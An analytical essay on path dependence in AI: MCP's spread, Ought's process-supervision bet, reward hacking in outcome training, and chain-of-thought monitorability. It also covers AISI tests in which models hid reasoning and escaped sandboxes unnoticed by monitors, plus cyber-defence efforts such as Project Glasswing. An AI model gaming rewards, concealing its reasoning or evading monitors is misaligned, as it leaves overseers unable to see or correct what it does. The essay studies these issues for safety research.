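*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, says that a track gauge becomes more valuable to each railway as more connecting lines use it. Railways have mostly kept their gauges while replacing steam locomotives with diesel and electric ones. AI also has some parts that connect things, like a track gauge, and others that developers can replace, like a locomotive.

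The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Without a shared standard, connecting ten AI assistants to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors. With one, each assistant and each tool has to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. The protocol has the increasing returns in Arthur's model, because it becomes more useful to assistant developers as more tools support it and to toolmakers as more assistants do.

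The protocol has spread quickly. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the protocol had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. The protocol's adoption by Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI for ChatGPT and Google for Gemini, is better evidence of its spread. Many companies also use it out of public view to connect AI to their customer records and internal documents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If the standard changed, somebody would have to redo each of those connections.

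Openness probably helped, as GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* suggests, because a company has less to fear from a rival's standard if the rival can't withdraw it or charge for it. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block made the founding contributions. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic promised that the protocol would remain open-source and neutral between vendors. Giving up control this way can make a design last longer, but it leaves the original designer with less say over what the design becomes.

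MCP's design has also changed. In July 2026 the maintainers made the largest update since launch, which McCaffrey (2026) describes in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*. They strengthened authentication (the checks on who is connecting) and adopted a formal policy for retiring old features. Collingridge would probably have approved of the policy, because it makes later corrections easier. But the maintainers were still strengthening authentication twenty months after launch, when a great many companies had already built on earlier versions.

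It is too early to call the protocol locked in. It has the network effects that David described in typewriters, but switching would be much easier than it was for typists, who had to relearn a physical skill. A programmer can write an adapter between two protocols, which takes less work with AI coding tools. A developer can also support two standards at once.

AI models are like locomotives in that they can often be replaced without changing the system around them. When developers pretrain a new model from scratch, they can change both its architecture (how its calculations are arranged) and its training method. Customers can often keep the same connections and don't need to know what changed, so architectures and training recipes tend to last only a year or two. Reasoning models, for example, spread through the industry within about a year, even though many people were already using older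 models.

Some choices persist from one model to the next. Developers still use the transformer, which dates from 2017, though they have modified it a great deal. Engineers have tuned chips and software for transformers, which puts any replacement at a disadvantage. Developers also reuse data, code and skills. Ought, a research non-profit, has argued that training methods become entrenched too. But a safeguard that exists only in one model's parameters does not pass to a successor trained from scratch, so the developer has to build it again.

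An early choice about a technology is most likely to last when many other people build on it. If a widely used protocol required a person's approval before an AI could spend money, toolmakers and companies would design their products around that step, and removing it would mean changing all those products. But if a developer only trained one model to ask for approval, that behavior could disappear with the next model.

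## Can AI tools be built so that people can inspect them, and do they stay that way?

Many people who favour shaping AI want to build useful tools whose work a person can check, and to build them early enough that the rest of the field adopts the design. Ought made the clearest case for this in 2022. It was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers.

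### Ought's theory of change

Ought (2022) placed AI systems on a spectrum from outcome supervision, where developers train and check a system by looking only at the final result, to process supervision, where they look at the individual steps that lead to it. People already rely on process for things they cannot rehearse. Engineers had not watched similar telescopes unfold in space, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

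In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought argued that it was crucial to push towards process supervision straight away. In the short term, it said, process supervision lets people use AI on questions where nobody can observe the outcome in time to learn from it, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions. In the long term, it said, process supervision is safer because a capable system trained on outcomes will find ways to score well without doing the task well. Ought also argued that both methods tend to become entrenched but outcome-based systems are much harder to move away from, and that in 2022 it was still unclear which method would dominate the most powerful systems.

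The claim about entrenchment rests on a tradeoff between performance and ease of inspection. If a company builds a search tool out of separate parts, each with a job that a person can understand, it can nearly always raise the tool's overall score by adjusting all the parts together, but after enough adjustment no part has a clear job any more. MuZero, DeepMind's system for playing Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the game. DeepMind trained all the components jointly to choose winning moves, so the workings of that component need not correspond to anything a player would recognise.

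Ought described a weaker, opposing pressure that could keep systems process-based. Such a system might contain a reviewer that rejects any change that would blur the roles of its parts. Ought admitted that this would protect only individual systems, and that machine learning had historically moved the other way. Researchers in computer vision and language had started with structured systems and then replaced them with ones trained end to end.

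Ought thought the effort worthwhile anyway. It needed only most systems to be process-based by the time AI began to transform the economy. It also argued that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably want to switch to supervising process for the most important uses, and could do so only if somebody had already worked out how. This last argument is more modest than the rest, because the know-how would be worth having even if the field ignored it for years.

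### One literature review done two ways

Ought gave the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. A process-based assistant first specifies what kind of iron the question is about, and for what benefit. It then searches for papers and checks whether each study's participants resemble this person, whether the study is either a randomised trial or an analysis that pools several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none survive, it relaxes the question and searches again.

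Ought planned to divide the work further. To find out whether a trial was double-blind, for instance, a small model might check one paragraph for mention of a placebo and mark the phrase it relied on. A reader who distrusts the conclusion can find and dispute the step that excluded a particular study. The checklist may still be poor (Ought called its own "far from a great process"), but the reader can see what is wrong with it.

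An outcome-based developer would instead train one model to go straight from question to answer, and reward the answers that score well. The model might read the same papers and give better advice, but there would be no list of rejected studies to inspect. The answers would also be hard to score, because nobody will know for years whether the iron helped. The developer would probably use readers' ratings, which reward an answer for sounding right.

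Many real systems fall in between. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early system for answering questions from the web, searched, extracted passages and wrote the answer in separate steps, but it learned how to search from ratings of the final answers.

When Ought published its case, a commenter on LessWrong objected that human supervision is scarce and might be better used on specifying outcomes more carefully than on Ought's complex modular processes. This turned out to be a good prediction in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

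### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

For a while the evidence favoured Ought. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two kinds of supervision on hard problems from school mathematics competitions. One model, based on GPT-4, wrote many step-by-step solutions to each problem. A second model, the reward model, scored them, and the researchers counted how often the top-scoring solution had the right answer.

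The outcome-supervised reward model was trained to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. For the process-supervised model, paid labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. This model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances together to score the solution. A ten-step solution with a 95% chance at every step scores about 0.60. If one of those steps drops to 10%, the score falls to about 0.06.

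The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from up to 1,860 attempts at each. On recent science and mathematics exams that could not have been in the models' training data, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different data. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with smaller models. They gave every small model the same solutions, marked by the large process-supervised model instead of by people. Process supervision still did better, regardless of the amount of data. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had earlier found no difference in accuracy on easier, grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the smaller number of labels in that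 study.

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because it was safer and also performed better, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. If that had held generally, Ought's success would have depended little on luck. But they tested only how well a reward model ranks finished solutions, and deliberately left out the next step of using it to train the model that writes them.

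OpenAI was already getting results from another approach, training models to reason. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a research project in mid-2023 produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up this training. The public got a detailed method for training such a model in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

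DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, and placed no other constraint on how the model reasoned. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training program compared each attempt's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

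Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes every step in the correct attempts more likely, including any bad step that did no damage, and every step in the wrong ones less likely. This method is crude, but it doesn't need people to grade the attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

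DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, and gave three reasons for dropping the idea. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic marking may be unreliable and human marking does not scale. Third, when a learned model assigns the rewards, the model in training learns to get high rewards without reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the rest of the training process.

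These findings are compatible with those of Lightman and colleagues, since DeepSeek agreed that step-by-step scoring ranks finished answers well. But a judge that ranks well can still fail when used for training, because the model being trained has thousands of rounds in which to find and exploit its mistakes. Later researchers mostly report the same trade-off. According to *VeriGate* (2026), judges that score steps make learning more efficient but can be exploited. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome checks as harder to game and step labels as far more expensive.

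Some researchers are trying to keep the steps but remove the learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code checks each step against a declared specification. That removes one thing a model could exploit, but it works only where someone can specify in advance what a valid step looks like, which is hard for a step like "this study's participants resemble me".

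### Reasoning that people could partly read

Reasoning models wrote pages of mostly readable working, known as a chain of thought, before they answered. This turned out to be revealing, though one might have expected training on outcomes to produce models that nobody could follow.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, gives two reasons for this. First, a model has to write its reasoning down on hard tasks. A transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each word or part of a word it writes, and results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the text. The model therefore has to write out any long series of steps that depend on one another, much as most people need paper for long division. Second, a model often writes its reasoning down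 on easier tasks too, though it may not need to, because it learned from human writing, but this habit is less dependable than the need to write on hard tasks.

The written reasoning was also fairly candid, because training graded only the answer. A model about to exploit a flaw in a test often wrote that it would, in phrases like "Let's hack". A second AI system could read the reasoning and alert a person. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs.

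The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Models' written reasoning gave developers a good deal of monitorability, although no one designed it for that purpose. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes this to "good fortune rather than inevitability".

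Korbak and colleagues called this monitorability fragile because several ordinary development decisions could end it. If developers train much more heavily on outcomes, the reasoning may drift away from plain language. R1-Zero already mixed English and Chinese in the same passage. Developers might also reward reasoning for looking good. Even if they reward only the answer, training can affect the reasoning too, since the same parameters produce both. Finally, developers might adopt an architecture that can reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

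DeepSeek had done one of these things in the later training of R1, when it scored the reasoning as well as the answer for harmlessness. This kind of scoring rewards reasoning that looks harmless, whatever the model goes on to do.

This is awkward for Ought, because rewarding the written reasoning is a form of process supervision. Korbak and colleagues warned that it might make the text a less faithful guide to how a model reaches its decisions, though they also thought some versions might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. Ought's design is less exposed to this problem because it gave small models narrow tasks and let people check each result, rather than grading one large model on how its written reasoning reads.

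### How monitorability declined in 2026

The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their chains of thought, even when researchers told them to, and that training after pretraining made them worse at it. A model that cannot control its written reasoning probably cannot use it to mislead a monitor.

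By September, safety researchers were arguing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on this. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, according to draganover (2026) in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, which means it passes information through the same layers several times before writing the next word and can take more steps between words.

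OpenAI's own researchers then looked for the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, but the results suggest that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

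The finding about pretraining is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes that companies will keep models' reasoning readable, because a company can hardly decline to make its models better at predicting text, which is the main purpose of pretraining. It can, however, decline to adopt a new architecture or avoid rewarding the chain of thought. draganover collects further evidence that better prediction leads to more unwritten reasoning, and wants every frontier company to publish how the two are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

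AISI found a similar decline in its tests. On 2 December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had assessed in May how this might happen, using 25 expert interviews and other evidence. The technical report behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says that some of the properties are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

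A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

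The institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off test environments, while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its test runs. If it refused about as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six there. The institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But if reasoning becomes unreadable, developers will have to rely more on monitoring actions, and this test suggests that some models are getting better at evading that kind of monitoring too.

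Developers may be able to restore some monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for making the model's output easier to predict. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable, each in a different way, and all three became more monitorable. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion, particularly as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

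### How Ought's bet turned out

Elicit did well, growing from about 1,500 monthly users when Ought published its plans to about 10,000 by August 2022. In 2023 it left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ought had also wanted Elicit to change how other people built AI, but the companies at the frontier took the opposite approach.

Some of Ought's premises have held up well. Models trained on outcomes do game the measures used to score them, as Ought expected. DeepSeek acknowledges that its method needs a reliable way to check answers, which tasks like writing lack. Process supervision may therefore still be useful for much the same tasks where Ought thought it would help most.

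Ought was also right that developers would find it hard to move away from outcome training, though entrenchment may not be the reason. Developers replace their training recipes every year or two, so they have regular chances to switch. They have kept using outcome rewards because these keep producing better models, and an early lead for process supervision would probably not have changed that.

The premise that a determined push in 2022 could still decide the matter proved wrong. Such a push could have worked only if process-based systems were roughly as good as outcome-trained ones on the tasks that frontier companies care about most. Lightman and colleagues gave some reason to think they were in 2023, but by 2025 outcome-trained reasoning models had overtaken process-based systems.

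That failure also weakens Ought's answer to another worry. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether a good research assistant would speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. Ought replied that Elicit would contribute somewhat to capabilities, but would also produce more and better thinking about catastrophic risks and shift machine learning towards a safer way of building systems. It argued that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up capabilities much, it would be just as useful to safety researchers. Ought meant to favour those researchers, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

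A general tool helps both capabilities and safety researchers, but there are more capabilities researchers. Suppose there are ten for every safety researcher, and the tool makes all of them 10% more productive. The capabilities side gains the equivalent of one researcher and the safety side a tenth of one. The ratio between them stays the same, but dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. To benefit safety overall, Ought needed either to favour safety researchers heavily or to change how the field built AI, and it did not manage the second. Elicit probably did little harm, since it was a small product and general chatbots could soon do much of the same work.

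Whether an inspectable design lasts when it reduces performance seems to depend on how large the loss is and who wants to inspect it. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language because people preferred readable reasoning, even though its tests showed that this made the model slightly worse. A scientist who has to defend a literature review wants to see which sentence in which paper supports each claim, and may accept a slower or less fluent tool to get that. A tool like Elicit can offer this whatever model it runs on, because the scientist checks the quotation against the paper and does not need to know how the model found it.

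A frontier company has weaker reasons to keep its models' reasoning readable. As with other safety measures, much of the benefit goes to outsiders, while the company bears the full loss from having a less capable model. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results, to weigh them before adopting a new architecture, and to consider returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. A company gives up little by doing these things as long as its readable model is also its best one. Extra training of the kind that Bakker and Anwar propose might reduce the loss in capability, but each company would have to repeat it for every new model.

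## Can protective uses of AI be brought forward ahead of dangerous ones?

Ought wanted to change how the whole field built AI. A more modest approach is to accept the methods frontier companies use and try to change the order in which applications arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. This is differential technological development applied to AI, mostly by speeding up the protective applications.

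*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research non-profit Forethought, makes the fullest case for this strategy. It argues that some AI tools could help people avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Forethought thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that the right share could easily pass half once the tools become important.

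### Which tools, and how to speed them up

Forethought divides the tools into three groups. Epistemic tools help people foresee problems and think clearly about them. For example, if two rival governments both trusted a forecasting system with a strong track record, they would be more likely to agree about what was coming. Coordination tools help groups make agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could search through far more possible deals than a team of diplomats, and an AI arms inspector could check that a country was complying without leaking other information. Risk-targeted tools each address one danger, for example by automating alignment research or detecting a new virus early enough to contain it.

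The arms inspector would also help people who want to slow AI, because countries are more likely to accept a slowdown if they can check on one another. But Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, or let humanity commit itself to choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

A group that wants one of these tools sooner can collect examples of the task done well and devise a way to grade attempts, since developers make faster progress on tasks they can score. It can also build scaffolding, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and splits a job into steps. The next generation of models may make the scaffolding obsolete, but the work is still worthwhile if the tool is useful at a critical time. As AI takes over more research, progress on a tool will depend increasingly on how much compute it gets, so the group can try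 to persuade companies and governments to allocate some. Finally, it can increase demand for the tool by designing a better interface or by preparing a ministry to use a forecasting system as soon as a good one exists.

None of this is likely to bring a tool forward by decades, because companies build most valuable tools fairly soon after they become possible. Forethought thinks the gain might be only weeks or a few months for tools with obvious commercial value. It might be many months or even years for tools that few customers will pay for.

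### Why a few months can matter

Suppose a dangerous capability is due in month 12 and the defence against it in month 15, leaving people exposed for three months. The table shows what happens if somebody changes the timing.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Defence comes four months sooner | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Danger comes four months later | 16 | 15 | 0 |
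| Both come four months later | 16 | 19 | 3 |
| AI slows by four months, defence work continues at half speed | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| AI slows by four months, defence work continues at full speed | 16 | 15 | 0 |

Delaying both leaves the gap as it was, which is a common objection to slowing AI as a whole. But this assumes that work on the defence stops during the delay. Suppose instead that it continues at a fraction f of its normal speed during a slowdown of d months. The danger then arrives d months later, but the defence arrives only d × (1 − f) months later. If the gap was g months to begin with, it becomes

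g − d × f

To close a three-month gap, defence work must continue at 75% or more of its normal speed during a four-month slowdown, or at least 37.5% during an eight-month one.

The value of f depends on what the defence needs. If it needs a better AI model than anyone has yet, as fully automated alignment research probably does, work on it will mostly stop when models stop improving. If it needs people to repair software or train staff, the work can carry on.

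A few months matter more when AI is improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks frontier models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows about 1.8-fold in four months. Newer models then beat the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

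In the example, bringing the defence forward works exactly as well as holding back the danger. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer bringing the defence forward. It is easier, because one group can build a tool alone, whereas holding a technology back usually requires agreement from everyone who might build it. It also provokes less opposition, since people who want a technology have reason to resent a delay, but almost nobody objects to a better early-warning system for pandemics. Forethought still thinks slowing risky developments should be part of the effort, but considers it less promising and less neglected.

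### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed a broader idea in a November 2023 blog post, "My techno-optimism". The d/acc research group describes the post as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls the idea "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to accelerate technology, but to favour technologies that help us defend ourselves over those that help us cause harm.

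Buterin's version covers defensive technology of every kind, while Forethought's covers only AI tools and concentrates on existential risks. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* explains that Buterin prefers defensive technologies to centralised control. Forethought is more willing to work through whoever already has power, for example by persuading the heads of AI companies to allocate compute. An AI company that gives its best model only to defenders it has chosen therefore fits Forethought's strategy better than Buterin's.

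Buterin also supports some restraint. His 2025 post proposes legal liability for the people who build, supply and use AI, and a global "soft pause" that would work through industrial hardware, according to Coinlive. But his defensive proposals have been easier to act on. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a programme for defensive companies inspired by his first post, 80,000 Hours reported.

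### Giving defenders a head start in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a good place to test the strategy because people count the flaws they find and the ones they fix. The danger has arrived quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every run they completed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

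AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public could not have got the same help just by asking. Still, its chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer. In practice, nobody knows in advance that a danger will arrive in month 12, so a defence that seems to be on schedule may be late.

The skills that let a model break into a network also help the people who guard it. It would be hard to speed up only the defensive use, so which use comes first depends mostly on who gets the model first. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic explained in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing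 reach* (2026) reported that the company soon extended the programme to more organisations. OpenAI likewise limited a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

Restricted access brings defensive uses forward and delays dangerous ones, but the delay lasts only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimate of that delay comes from its cybersecurity index, where the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is about twice Raschka's figure for the general lag. In July, AISI estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs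 comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Restricted access gives defenders a head start of perhaps half a year, or less if a rival releases a similar closed model with weak safeguards. This should be long enough to fix a promptly reported flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and the software industry usually allows about 45 more days for users to update before anyone publishes the details. Together these take about two months, which leaves four months of a six-month head start to check the flaw and report it.

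### Finding flaws and fixing them

Many companies used the time well. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in this software, and the numbers fall sharply from one stage to the next.

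| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. A patch protects people only once they install it, and Anthropic notes that its figures do not show how many people have done so.

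VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company examined the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings and counted only 217 marked as fixed. Just 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism is valid but some rests on a misreading. It also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies like Microsoft and Cisco often patch their own software quietly.

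VulnCheck also says that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but a successful head start would produce the same result, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers use them.

The burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. By May, some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 19 of the first 34 reports Stenberg assessed were not vulnerabilities and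 six were minor. When outside firms reviewed the findings first, they confirmed 94% as real. Unreviewed reports leave the checking to volunteers, who were already the bottleneck.

Even a good patch can put users at risk until they install it. Open-source developers publish their changes, so an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which an open-weight model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. If AI makes it faster to write patches but people install them no sooner, attackers will have more chances to do this.

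Adoption therefore looks like the most useful of Forethought's methods in cybersecurity. Paying maintainers or installing updates automatically would shorten the queue of unfixed flaws, while another model that finds flaws would mostly lengthen it. Companies that own their code already fix it faster. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic security product, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly because they did not have to wait for a volunteer to fix the code.

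It also suggests that a general slowdown in AI would help defenders here, because they have tens of thousands of possible flaws to check and thousands of known ones to repair, and none of that work requires a better model. In terms of the example, f is high. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that a wave of critical vulnerabilities had strained emergency responders by late October 2026, although he took this as a sign that the system was working.

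### Proving that software has no flaws

Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program behaves correctly on every input of a given kind, while an ordinary test checks only some inputs. It used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, or collections of reusable code. The work started from existing test programs in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned these tests into proofs that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash. Some of the code had bugs, including some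 that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude had to fix them before it could complete the proofs.

People don't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again. A developer can therefore tolerate any number of mistakes in the model's attempts. Ought hoped for this kind of inspectable output, though people may be unable to follow how the model produces it.

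Proving that code is free of certain bugs also favours defenders more than searching for bugs does. An attacker can exploit a bug, but gains very little from a proof that a library has none of that kind. The two overlap somewhat, because a failed proof can reveal a bug.

The guarantees are still narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on one type of chip. A program that meets all these conditions can still let in somebody with a stolen password. If Claude had to repair a library first, the library's users are safe only once they switch to the repaired version. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that anyone who pays for verification also have a concrete plan for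 getting people to adopt the verified code. It also calls for more benchmarks and for tools that fit into programmers' normal work, similar to Forethought's suggestions.

### Would the useful tools arrive anyway?

People who build protective tools can be replaceable too, since a business may have been about to build the same tool for profit. Forethought adds that outside investment may displace the business's own, so progress soon returns to its previous course. Better AI may also make the work trivial to repeat a year later.

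Forethought replies that markets need time to adjust, perhaps a year or two, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at the right moment. It also recommends choosing tools that the market neglects. In cybersecurity, banks and software companies have good reason to pay to secure their own systems, but no customer has much reason to pay for the upkeep of a free software library, even though it may protect millions of people. Extra money will probably do more good supporting such a library than funding another commercial security product. The market for treaty verification tools is smaller still, since only a few governments would buy them.

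A protective tool could also speed up AI in general, which was the worry about Elicit. Forethought thinks this effect would be very small for something like a negotiation tool, which has little to do with how companies build AI. It could be substantial for automated alignment research, because a system that can do that research can probably help with other AI research too. Suppose such a system brings the defence forward from month 15 to month 11, but also brings the danger forward from month 12 to month 10. People are then exposed for one month instead of three. But they also have two fewer months to prepare for every other danger that arrives with more capable AI, and the system may not protect against those.

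## Does a careful company at the frontier make AI safer or only faster?

The most ambitious way to shape AI is to build frontier models more carefully than anyone else. A company that tries this has the same problem as one building an automated alignment researcher, because its work may make AI safer but also brings dangerous capabilities closer. Anthropic is the best-known example, and its chief executive acknowledges both effects.

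### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it, and that a careful company can lower the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Once a company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it. Its good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match those practices, and its detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry.

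Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because they liked some responsible practice there, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He doesn't name a practice, which makes the example hard to check. Hiring also can't spread a practice that recruits have never heard of or don't care about.

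Amodei thinks the race to the top works to some extent for any company but better for the leader, which can pull others along more strongly. He admits this creates a tension, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

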